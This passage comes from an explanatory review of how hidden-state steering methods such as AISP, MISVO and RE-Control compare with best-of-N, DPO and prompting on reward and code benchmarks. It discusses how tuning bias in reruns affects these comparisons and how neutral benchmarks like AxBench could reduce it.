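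The same soon happened to AISP. In its developers' tests, it beat best-of-N sampling on reward in all 12 settings and solved 41.4% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 34.1% for best-of-N. Entesari and colleagues then compared it with their own method, MISVO, which also edits the last hidden state but penalises edits according to how much they change the output probabilities. The table shows two of their tests, one measuring reward on SHP prompts and the other using MBPP+, a different set of programming problems. The MBPP+ result for AISP is from the better of two strengths.

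| Model | SHP reward: best-of-N | SHP reward: AISP | SHP reward: MISVO | MBPP+ (%): best-of-N | MBPP+ (%): AISP | MBPP+ (%): MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemma3, 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

In tests by Entesari and colleagues, AISP again beat best-of-N on SHP with all four models. On code, it did worse than best-of-N with two of the three models. MISVO beat AISP in every case except SHP with Llama 3. Entesari and colleagues used the same values for two of AISP's three main settings across all models, whereas AISP's developers had chosen all three separately for each combination of base model, reward model and dataset. MISVO may be the better method, but it is unclear how much of its lead would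 remain if AISP's developers had done the tuning.

Such reruns are still useful because the bias has a known direction. A rerun that favours the older method deserves more trust than one that favours the new method. Zhang and colleagues had no reason to make BiPO and LoReFT look good, yet both beat CAST on ConFiQA with Qwen2-7B. This is solid evidence that the two methods work on this task, while their poor scores on summaries are weaker evidence against them.

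The same reasoning limits what the Pref-CTRL paper can show about RE-Control and DPO. Ashrafi and colleagues needed Pref-CTRL to beat RE-Control but had no stake in whether DPO did. Still, if they tuned RE-Control poorly, it would lose to DPO too. RE-Control's loss to DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons therefore casts real doubt on the original claim but doesn't settle which method is better.

One easy safeguard is to reproduce the older method's published score before comparing anything with it. For RE-Control, that would mean getting close to 75.6% on Vicuna with the original reward model, judge and 30 steps before changing any conditions. This check isn't reported for any of the four reruns. If a group can't reach the published score, either the original result or the rerun has a problem. If it can, poor tuning is a much less likely explanation for a later loss.

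### Benchmarks that compare many methods

A neutral comparison would avoid most of these problems. The closest is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods using the same concepts and the same judge. Steering through hidden states did far worse on it than prompting and fine-tuning. Its Stanford developers weren't strictly neutral, because they introduced their own hidden-state method with it. But prompting beat that method too, and the result is more believable because it went against their interest.

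However, AxBench has no DPO or RLHF baseline. It compares hidden-state methods with prompts, SFT and LoRA on Gemma models that Google had already aligned, and its task is very different from ordinary preference tasks. The low scores for steering show that a method can do well in its own paper's tests and still score below a well-written prompt, but not that a hidden-state method would lose to DPO on helpfulness. Kong and colleagues included a prompt among their baselines, while the main comparisons for RAHF, PaLRS and CAST were with other kinds of training and steering.

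Wehner and colleagues' survey covers more methods but includes no experiments of its own. Its counts favour representation engineering over fine-tuning, though this isn't strong evidence, because most of the results come from groups reporting on their own new method rather than from independent laboratories. A group whose method loses to fine-tuning is also less likely to publish. The counts cover fine-tuning in general, so they can't show how often the losing method was RLHF or DPO, or how well the losing model was trained.

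The studies that tuned preference training most carefully did not test hidden-state methods. Two of them, one by Xu, Fu and colleagues and the other by Ivison and colleagues, compared PPO with DPO across several datasets, and neither group had a hidden-state method to promote. No published neutral study has yet compared hidden-state methods with baselines trained that well.
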